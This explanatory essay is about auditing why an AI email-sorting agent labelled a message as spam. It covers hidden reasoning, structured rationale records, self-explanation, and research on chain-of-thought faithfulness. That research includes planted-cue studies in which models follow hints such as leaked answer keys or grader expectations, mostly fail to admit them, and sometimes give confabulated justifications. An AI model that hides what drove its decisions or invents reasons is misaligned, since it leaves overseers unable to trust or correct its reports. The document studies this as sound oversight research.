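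According to Anthropic's documentation, its newer models return an error if the customer sets any temperature other than the default. An engineer replaying a decision therefore can't switch off sampling and has to rely on repeated runs.

### A classifier that reasons from a written policy

A company that wants to keep the full reasoning text can run an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software that serves its open models can return the raw text alongside a summary. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models for classification, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The operator gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it outputs a label. The reasoning appears in a separate channel, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*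 describes as critical for teams that need to audit why the model made a classification.

The published results come from OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. The two other tests used public datasets and the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that needed a flag and R is the share of items needing a flag that the model flagged.

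| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score 46.3% on this test and still be right about most individual policies. For example, if each text came with five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time. The larger safeguard model beat the general model it was built from by about 14 points, so the extra training helped. We can't tell from these figures whether writing out the reasoning helped, because the general models also reason and OpenAI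 didn't include a version that outputs only a label.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends its safeguard models for nuanced subjects, for teams with few labelled examples, and for cases where an explainable label matters more than speed. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models. It describes them as slow and expensive to run on everything that appears on a platform. For its own Safety Reasoner, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to assess.

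Reasoning used as an explanation can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received, so an auditor may read a careful application of a rule the company never wrote. The auditor can at least compare the reasoning with the policy. A hosted model's summary of its reasoning may be too short for that comparison.

### What formats and written reasons do to accuracy

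Companies usually ask models for answers in a fixed format such as JSON, which is text arranged in named fields, so that a program can read them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested how this affects accuracy. They gave five models three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, and varied how strictly they imposed the format, from ordinary prose to "JSON mode", in which the provider's software restricts the tokens the model may choose so that the result is valid JSON. Each response had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

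Strict formats generally lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks. One of the largest drops was related to the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode response gave the answer before the reason, so the model had in effect answered without reasoning and then filled in the reasoning field.

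On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as the looser formats in most cases and sometimes better. It clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a patient's disease from 49 options. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode reduces selection errors by narrowing the possible answers. These results are encouraging for an agent that sorts email into four classes.

Some of the reported drop in accuracy may also have come from syntax errors. Claude 3 Haiku scored 23% on school arithmetic problems when the prompt prescribed a set of JSON fields, compared with 87% when it asked for JSON without prescribing them. Tam and colleagues report that a program couldn't parse 60% of that model's JSON answers on the same problems. They used another model to extract the answers, which should have limited the effect of these errors on the scores, but errors this common make the drop hard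 to interpret.

Later in 2024 providers began to enforce the exact fields. Tam and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Ordinary prose | JSON mode | Enforced fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining last letters | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Enforced fields recovered most of the loss and did better than prose on the last task. The remaining differences are smaller than those from rewording the prompt, which changed prose scores by several points. A third method avoids the trade-off by having the model answer in prose, then using a second call to convert the answer into fields. This scored almost the same as prose, apart from occasional conversion errors. A company that uses this method should store both texts, since the fields paraphrase the original reason.

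Asking a model to explain its reasoning can make its decisions less accurate. Rombaut and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which it lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on tasks that people do better by intuition. Some sorting tasks may be like this. This can be tested by having the model sort the same few hundred labelled emails with and without being asked for a reason, then comparing its accuracy.

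All the models in these format tests are far less capable than today's, and models now reason differently. The models Tam and colleagues tested reasoned inside the visible answer, so a label-first format kept them from reasoning before they chose a label. A current model with thinking switched on writes hidden reasoning text before it fills in any field, so the order of the visible fields should matter less for accuracy. The order still matters for the stored record, because a rationale written after the label can't have influenced the label, whatever the hidden text contained.

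Suppose a label takes 2 tokens, a structured record takes 120, and the hidden reasoning takes 300, which is near the low end of what OpenAI describes. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, classifying a thousand emails a night would cost 2 cents with labels alone, $1.22 with records added, and $4.22 with hidden reasoning as well. The email company can afford that, but a platform with 100 million posts a day would pay $2,000 a day for labels alone and $422,000 with records and reasoning included. All three providers charge for the full reasoning, even if the customer receives only a summary or none of it.

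### A structured trace for the email

Since the reasoning text is often unavailable, the rationale fields have to carry most of the explanation. One paragraph of free text under the heading "reason" is easy to ask for but difficult for a program to check. Here is a more useful record for the archived email, with the parts that the software knows kept separate from the parts that the model writes:

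```
from the software
  trace_id       7f3a…
  message_id     msg-48211
  model          mail-sorter-2
  instructions   version 14
  reasoning      212 tokens, summary empty

from the model, in this order
  evidence       "return my $240 within 14 days or I will go to court"
  rule           SPAM-2
  alternative    legal: "threatens a lawsuit but names no contract"
  label          spam
  confidence     0.90
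```

In version 14 of the instructions, SPAM-2 is the line "treat demands for money from unknown senders as spam". The model may also answer "unsure" in the label field, and the software then leaves the message in a queue for a person. Making "unsure" a fifth label works better than adding a separate field for abstaining, because that field could contradict the label.

The evidence comes first so that the customer's words are already in the model's context when it picks a rule. Once the model writes "SPAM-2", the label is nearly settled, because that rule leads to only one class. An engineer who wants to know when the model made its choice can look at the rule field. Confidence comes last because it is about the label.

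Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. A prompt that asks for a quotation and a rule number is less likely to be refused than one that asks the model to show its thinking, and a program can partly check the answer.

| Field | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The quotation occurs word for word in the email | Whether that passage affected the label, or whether a more important one is missing |
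| Rule | The rule exists in version 14 and leads to the stated label | Whether the rule fits the email, or whether the model relied on it |
| Alternative | It is one of the permitted classes and differs from the label | Whether the model came close to choosing it |
| Label | It is one of the five permitted values | Whether it is right |
| Confidence | It is a number from 0 to 1 | Whether it is accurate for this email |

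If the model cites SPAM-7 but the instructions contain only six spam rules, the program can reject the record. This guards against the invented policy language that OpenAI warned about. If the quotation isn't in the email, the model has paraphrased or made it up. When a check fails, the program can ask the model again, but it should also store the failed attempt, because a log of only successful attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is.

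The record for msg-48211 passes every check. The quotation is in the email, SPAM-2 exists, and "legal" is a permitted class. Yet in the replay, the label changed when the engineer removed the sender's address, which the record doesn't mention. A program can establish that the record is well formed and consistent with the files, but not that it is faithful. The rule cited here is at least close to what the replay showed, since an unknown sender is part of the rule. Under different instructions, the same model might cite a rule about threats and still pass the checks.

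The confidence figure needs to be calibrated before anyone uses it. Suppose staff review 200 messages with a stated confidence of 0.90 and find that 150 have the right label. The company should then read 0.90 as about 75%. This is an average, so accuracy can be lower for some groups of messages, such as those involving free email addresses.

The engineer can test the "unsure" option in a similar way, by running 50 emails that fit both billing and legal through the agent and counting how often it abstains. If it almost never does, the option has little effect in practice.

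### Asking the model later

If the manager has no such record, they may paste the email into the same model and ask why it went to spam. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. Psychologists had similar doubts about people's reports about themselves long before.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices from general ideas about what causes such choices, much as an outside observer would. Such an explanation can be correct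 if the real cause is one that people would think of.

The same probably applies to the manager's question. A language model's training text contains a lot about why messages count as spam, so the model may give the threat as its reason even if the free address caused the label. In experiments where the cause was known, models often left it out of their explanations.

The manager can easily test this by asking about a decision the agent never made. She pastes the same email into a new conversation, says the agent sorted it into "billing", and asks why. If the model defends "billing" just as fluently, she should give little weight to its defence of "spam".

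In a related experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier computation, it accepted the word more often and gave a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the reason was made up, and Lindsey calls this introspective ability unreliable. When a manager pastes an old email into a new conversation, the model's earlier internal state is not restored.

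The company has a better way to ask if it kept the whole exchange, including the signature, which contains the encrypted reasoning. It can send everything back unchanged and add the question at the end. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning text back into the prompt, and OpenAI has an equivalent for models that support it. The model then answers with its earlier reasoning in the prompt, although the company still can't see that reasoning.

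Only the original model and certain others can read the encrypted text. On newer Claude models, changing the instructions or an earlier message can make the request fail. The question has to ask about the decision, because a request to repeat the reasoning may be refused. Even if the request succeeds, the answer can at best reflect what the model wrote that night.

### Reconstruction by a second model

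Rombaut and colleagues designed Watson for models that answer without writing any reasoning. It leaves the original agent alone and uses a second copy, the surrogate, to work out afterwards what the reasoning might have been:

1. The surrogate runs the same model with the same settings as the original.
2. It receives the original prompt and the original output, and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. Some models can fill a gap between two given texts. For models that can't, the surrogate reasons from the prompt alone, and Watson discards every attempt that ends in a different output.
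3. Watson repeats this to collect several different lines of reasoning.
4. It splits the original prompt into parts, usually sentences, hides one part at a time, and measures how far the token probabilities of the output shift.
5. Another model compares each line of reasoning with the most and least influential parts, by default ten of each. Watson discards any reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the others.
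6. It summarises the reasoning that remains.

The fourth step is a form of replay, which makes Watson more trustworthy than simply asking the model for its reasons. For the archived email, hiding the address should change the model's output substantially. Reasoning would then need to mention the address to pass the comparison, so reasoning that mentions only threats and deadlines would fail.

Watson's measurement can also miss two causes when each is sufficient on its own, because it hides only one part at a time. Reasoning that mentions the right part can still state the wrong rule. All three of the manager's possible rules mention the free address, so any of them could pass. The comparison also relies on a model's judgement.

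Discarding attempts can also hide useful information. Suppose the surrogate reasons about the email twenty times and reaches "legal" in eighteen of them. Watson discards those eighteen and builds its explanation from the two that ended in "spam". The discarded attempts would have been more useful to the manager, because they show that the model usually classifies this email correctly when it reasons first. An engineer who uses the method should record how many attempts it rejects.

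Rombaut and colleagues tested Watson on multiple-choice questions and two programming agents, and report that the reconstructed reasoning helped with both manual debugging and automatic correction. These results are evidence that the reasoning is useful, but not that it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Watson requires token probabilities and a model that can answer without reasoning. Users can no longer turn off reasoning in many of the newest hosted models, so Watson suits smaller models and models that a company runs itself.

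## Experiments that plant a known cause

The engineer found out what affected the archived email's label by removing parts of it. An experimenter can also add something, which researchers call a cue or a hint. If the addition changes the label, the experimenter knows one cause of the new label and can check whether the model's stated reason mentions it.

Suppose the engineer takes 500 emails that the agent correctly labelled "billing" and adds one line at the top of each: "A colleague thinks this is spam." The label changes to "spam" for 60 of them. The engineer reads those 60 stated reasons and finds the colleague in 15. The usual measure is

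share admitted = (cases that admit the cue) / (cases in which the cue changed the answer) = 15/60 = 25%

The other 440 emails don't count because the cue didn't change their labels, so there was no effect to mention. Some of the 60 changes may also be chance, since labels vary between runs. If re-running the 500 emails without the added line changes 6 labels to spam, then about 6 of the 60 changes probably had nothing to do with the colleague. A model that mentioned the cue every time the cue changed a label would then score only about 90%.

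### The first experiments

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman made this design well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

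Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of cue to test two models trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting such cues, it used them more but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. All four models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) starts from these results and covers many more models.

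### Twelve open-weight models

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models the same 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six cues for a question pointed to the same wrong option. A case counted if the model chose that option with the cue but not without it.

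| Cue | What the model received | Answers changed | Reasoning admits the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A claim that the model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A claim that a Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags with an "answer key" that names this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading system | A claim that the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
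| Leaked key | A claim that unauthorised access to the key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Order of options | The same question with this option moved to position (A) | 186 | Not scored |

For the five cues that consisted of text, Claude Sonnet 4 checked the reasoning for an acknowledgment of the cue and found one in 7,161 of 10,276 cases (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have about the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

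The models acknowledged improper cues, such as the leaked key, more often than social ones. Young suggests that training encourages models to point out ethical violations, while admitting deference to an expert conflicts with training to reason independently. The study didn't test this explanation. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a mail sorter may be less likely to acknowledge ordinary influences such as a sender's status, because they resemble the professor's opinion more than the leaked key.

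DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the difference isn't evidence of improvement. Young's cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge may have used a broader definition of an admission.

### What the answer leaves out

These rates are for the reasoning text, which customers of the large commercial providers can't read in full. Young also searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for keywords such as "professor" and "grader".

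| Model | Keyword in reasoning text | Keyword in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

The Claude judge rated DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reasoning text the best, but almost none of the model's answers mentioned the cue. A company that chose the model for that score and stored only its answers would lose nearly all mentions of the cue.

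*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, sorts 10,506 cases by where the keywords appeared: only in the reasoning text (55.4%), in both the reasoning and the answer (32.4%), in neither (11.8%), or only in the answer (0.5%).

The prompt asked the models to select one option and didn't ask for a justification, so GPT-OSS-120B usually answered with a single letter. That left no room for an admission, which helps explain its 0.0%. A company that requires a rationale, like the one in the email example, would at least have some text to read.

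That text could still mislead. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. In its reasoning text, DeepSeek-R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It then followed the cue to option D and argued in its answer that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. Young calls this argument, which appeared nowhere in the reasoning text, a confabulated justification. It reads like an expert's reason, and checking a record's format would not catch it.

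The keyword counts probably exaggerate the gap. "Consistent", "source" and "pattern" all counted as admissions, and the reasoning texts typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so some must have contained one of these words by chance. About 6.5% of the runs also hit a length limit, which may have cut off answers that would have mentioned the cue. Neither problem accounts for transcripts like the one about catheters.

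Someone who stores only the rationale can still learn from what it mentions. If it names the sender's address, the hidden reasoning very probably does too. A rationale that doesn't mention the address is much weaker evidence. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that the free address caused a label. Suppose also that the rationale would mention the address with probability a if it was the cause, and never otherwise. After reading a rationale that leaves it out, she should put the probability that the address was the cause at

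(1 − a) / (2 − a)

The result is 40% with a = 0.33, the share of answers with a keyword in the follow-up, so the rationale has barely changed her estimate. It is 11% with a = 0.88, the share for reasoning texts. Both results assume that a model never mentions a factor that had no influence. If models sometimes do, she can infer even less from an omission.

### The scorer changes the result

Both figures depend on what counts as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scorers to the 10,276 cases. A keyword search alone found an admission in 74.4%. A pipeline that accepted every keyword match and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models found 82.6%. The Claude judge's figure was the 69.7% given above. (The breakdown by type of cue implies about 82% for the keyword search alone, so the 74.4% is less secure than the other two.)

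The pipeline and the Claude judge disagree on about 27% of individual cases, but their overall rates differ by only 13 percentage points because many of the disagreements cancel out. In the expert opinion cases, the pipeline found an admission 97.3% of the time and the judge 53.9%. Only the pipeline counted an admission in 883 of these cases, and only the judge did in two. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 means two scorers agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree.

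In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, and then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pipeline accepts this because the text mentions the professor, but the judge rejects it because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. The experiment somewhat supports the judge, since the model chose a different answer when the prompt didn't mention a professor.

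Which scorer is more useful depends on what the manager wants from the rationale. If she wants a lead, a mention of the address is enough, because an engineer can then test it with a replay. If she wants to rely on the rationale without a replay, the rationale has to present the address as a reason for the label. When the reasoning text doesn't mention the address, the formula above gives 23% with the stricter judge's 69.7%, instead of 11%.

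The two scorers in *Lie to Me*, a pipeline and a judge, rank some models very differently, although the paper describes the relative rankings as stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. No human labelled any of the cases, so we can't tell which scorer is closer to a careful reader's judgment.

### Whether a reason has to mention the cue

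Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging a model's stated reason unfaithful because it doesn't mention the planted cue. A model's computation consists of a vast number of operations spread across the network, and a paragraph of text has to leave most of them out, so everything in it may be true even if the cue is missing. They would call such a reason incomplete rather than unfaithful.

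The first experiment reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of cue. At least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention the cue that had changed the answer. Two other tests were then applied to these failures. One replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The other made the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

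Both tests show that the reasoning text, or what it expresses, affected the answer, but not that the text stated the cause. In the email example, the free address might lead the model to write "looks like a scam", and that sentence might lead it to output "spam". Replacing the sentence with dots would then change the label, so the text would pass the test, but the manager still wouldn't learn that the address mattered. Zaman and Srivastava find that unmentioned cues can influence an answer through the reasoning in this way.

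Their third piece of evidence comes from repeated sampling. If the cue is missing because the text is selective, another attempt might include it. They generated 128 responses per question, kept the n in which the answer followed the cue, and counted the c that mentioned it. The chance that at least one of k responses drawn from these mentions the cue is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's opinion as the cue, this reached almost 0.9 for one model at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For answer tags and for black squares that marked the suggested option, more attempts hardly helped.

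A model can reach the figure of 0.9 even if it mentions the professor in only 13% of its responses, because its chance of doing so at least once in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The email company stores only one rationale per message. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing word doesn't prove a reason false. But if the missing factor decided the label, the manager fixes the wrong thing whether the rationale was false or incomplete. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a company may be able to fix an incomplete rationale by asking for more detail.

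### When models stop following cues

Mayne and colleagues also object that misleading hints change better models' answers less often, which leaves too few cases to score. They call this the vanishing signal problem. With 498 questions and a cue that changes 20% of the answers, there are about 100 cases, and a measured admission rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the cue changes only 2% of the answers, there are 10 cases and the margin is 28 points, and those 10 questions may be unusual. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

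In *Lie to Me*, Young found that cues still influenced open-weight models. On average across the six cues, between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers changed to match the cue, depending on the model. Newer models were not always harder to influence. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate, at 44.6%, compared with 36.8% for the older QwQ-32B from the same family, though DeepSeek's newer model followed cues less often than DeepSeek-R1.

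In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions about topics such as politics and ethics. Cues revealed the user's preference, and 43% to 58% of the answers matched it. This is weaker evidence that the cues influenced the answers than it seems, because every scenario appeared with cues for each of two opposing sides. A model that picked a side without regard to the cue would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but they can't rule out coincidental matches.

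Neither study includes the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that many companies use, and the objection may well apply to those. Using ordinary features of the input as cues would help. A capable model can resist a false hint about a chemistry question because it can work out the right answer. But it needs some information about an email's sender to sort mail well, so changes to features like that should keep affecting its labels. Mayne and colleagues' own solution uses ordinary differences between cases and tests whether an explanation helps predict what the model does with them.

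### From exam questions to email

The admission rate could be different when the cue is an email's sender rather than a hint planted in an exam question. On an exam question, the model often works out one answer while the cue points to another, and it has to deal with the conflict in its reasoning text. Sorting an email may involve no such conflict and hardly any steps. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that visible reasoning is most informative when a task requires explicit intermediate steps. By that argument, an email sorter's reasoning would tell us less than the exam results suggest.

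Most of the cues were also sentences that a model could easily quote. The order of the options came closest to being an unremarkable feature, and Young found no keyword in either the reasoning or the answer in about 38% of the option-order cases. That is more than three times the overall share, though it is based on only 186 cases. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly didn't mention the position of the stockings.

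The study by Gema and colleagues is closer to an agent's work. The cue conveyed a preference and came from emails, Slack messages, personal notes, browsing history or a user profile. It appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. The measure was strict, requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

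All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by margins ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when the cue was raw material rather than a summary, even among cues that models had rated about equally clear. Both causes of the archived email's label resemble the cues that these models acknowledged less often, since the failed customer search was a tool output and the free address was a raw detail. The comparison is loose, because these were questions about opinions, the researchers had written the tool call in advance, and some of the matching answers may have been coincidences with no decision to report.

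Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. Asking for this detail should help if the reasons are merely incomplete. They measured the share of all cued cases in which the answer matched the preference but the reasoning included no decision to follow it. The difference in this share between tool outputs and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the share for user messages rose. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

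As the researchers raised the reasoning setting from low to high, both sizes of GPT-OSS became steadily less likely to use a preference without recording it. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two settings. Following Google's advice to use little thinking for classification saves a company money, but it also makes the reasoning less informative if the company's model behaves like GPT-OSS.

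Reading the reasoning text may add little. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts for signs that a model had tailored its answer. It scored a transcript with tailoring higher than one without 71% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of cue; guessing would give 50%. Adding the reasoning text to the context and the answer raised this rate by at most 2 percentage points, and for cues from tools the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

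The email company can plant a cue in its own mail instead of relying on exam results. Suppose the engineer takes 300 complaints from company addresses that the agent sorted correctly, replaces each sender's address with one from a free email provider, and finds that 24 now go to spam. If six of the 24 stored rationales mention the sender, the admission rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 45%. The interval is wide, but the estimate applies to the company's own model, instructions and record format.

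## Tests of whether a reason predicts further decisions

Experiments with planted cues check whether a stated reason mentions one cause that researchers chose in advance, and they reveal little once a model stops following the cues. Simulatability tests need no planted cause. They check whether reading the reason helps a person predict what the model will do with similar items, as it should if the reason describes how the model decides.

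We have two stated reasons for the archived email. The free-text rationale was that the message used threats and a deadline to extract money. The structured record cited SPAM-2, the rule about demands for money from unknown senders. Suppose a reviewer uses each of them to predict whether the agent will label four other messages as spam:

| New message | Prediction from the rationale | Prediction from SPAM-2 | Agent's usual label |
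|---|---|---|---|
| The same email, but the search finds a customer record | Spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| The same email without the sender's address | Spam | Spam | Not spam |
| A polite invoice question from a free address, no customer record | Not spam | Not spam | Spam |
| A threat demanding a "fee" within 24 hours from a free address, no customer record | Spam | Spam | Spam |

A reviewer would predict one of the four decisions correctly from the rationale and two from the rule. The replay had suggested that the agent outputs "spam" when a free address and a missing customer record occur together, and a reviewer who knew this would predict all four correctly.

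### From leaked labels to new inputs

In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues measured simulatability as an observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Citing their work, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that free-text explanations cause a problem for this measure because they can give away the label. For example, an observer who reads "This is clearly a scam" can guess that the label was "spam" without learning anything about how the model chose it.

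Yanda Chen and colleagues, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), applied the idea to other inputs. The observer reads an item, the model's answer and the explanation, then infers what the model would answer to a new item or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. They wanted explanations to be general enough to reveal something about new inputs and precise enough that the observer's predictions match the model's answers.

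The new input has to be close to the old one. In an example from that paper, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. As Mayne and colleagues point out, this mostly tests whether the observer knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

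Their own measure, normalized simulatability gain, combines the two ideas. The observer predicts answers to closely related inputs, with and without the explanation, and sees the original answer both times, so an explanation that merely gives away that answer adds nothing. If A₁ is the accuracy with the explanation and A₀ the accuracy without it,

normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same gain. The maximum gain is 1. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

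### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which now have successors. Each model made yes-or-no decisions about records from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. A template turned each record into a few sentences describing, for example, a patient's age, chest pain and test results. The model returned an answer, an explanation, a list of the most important factors and a confidence level.

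The researchers then paired each item with a similar one, making 1,000 pairs per dataset. Except in the traffic dilemmas, which a program generated, both items came from the real data and differed in at most two features. Changing one feature to invent a variant can produce an impossible case. One such method produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40.

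Five models served as predictors. Four of them, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the 18. The explanations improved their average accuracy for every one of the 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Here are some of the results, along with the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong:

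| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

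The gain grew with model size in the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Raising the reasoning setting helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but did not help GPT-5.2.

The subject matter made a larger difference. Averaged over all models, the gain was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the traffic dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for the 12B version. Mayne and colleagues also tested written questions about social stereotypes, where the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. An email is free text like those questions, but sorting it is a practical judgement like those about patients and employees, so the company can't tell from these figures what gain to expect.

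Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they wrongly expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the pairs where it stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% when they had one. A person might not have this bias and would then benefit less. Any sensible explanation might also have helped correct the bias, whichever model wrote it.

### Explanations from other models

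Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's own explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same item. They used the top three models from each family and left out predictors from the family that had written the explanation.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
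| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations helped predictors more than the substitutes did in all five families, and every difference was statistically significant. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model they were predicting.

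In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman on a low salary would soon quit. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and entry-level job were poor for someone of her age and education. In the paired profile, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

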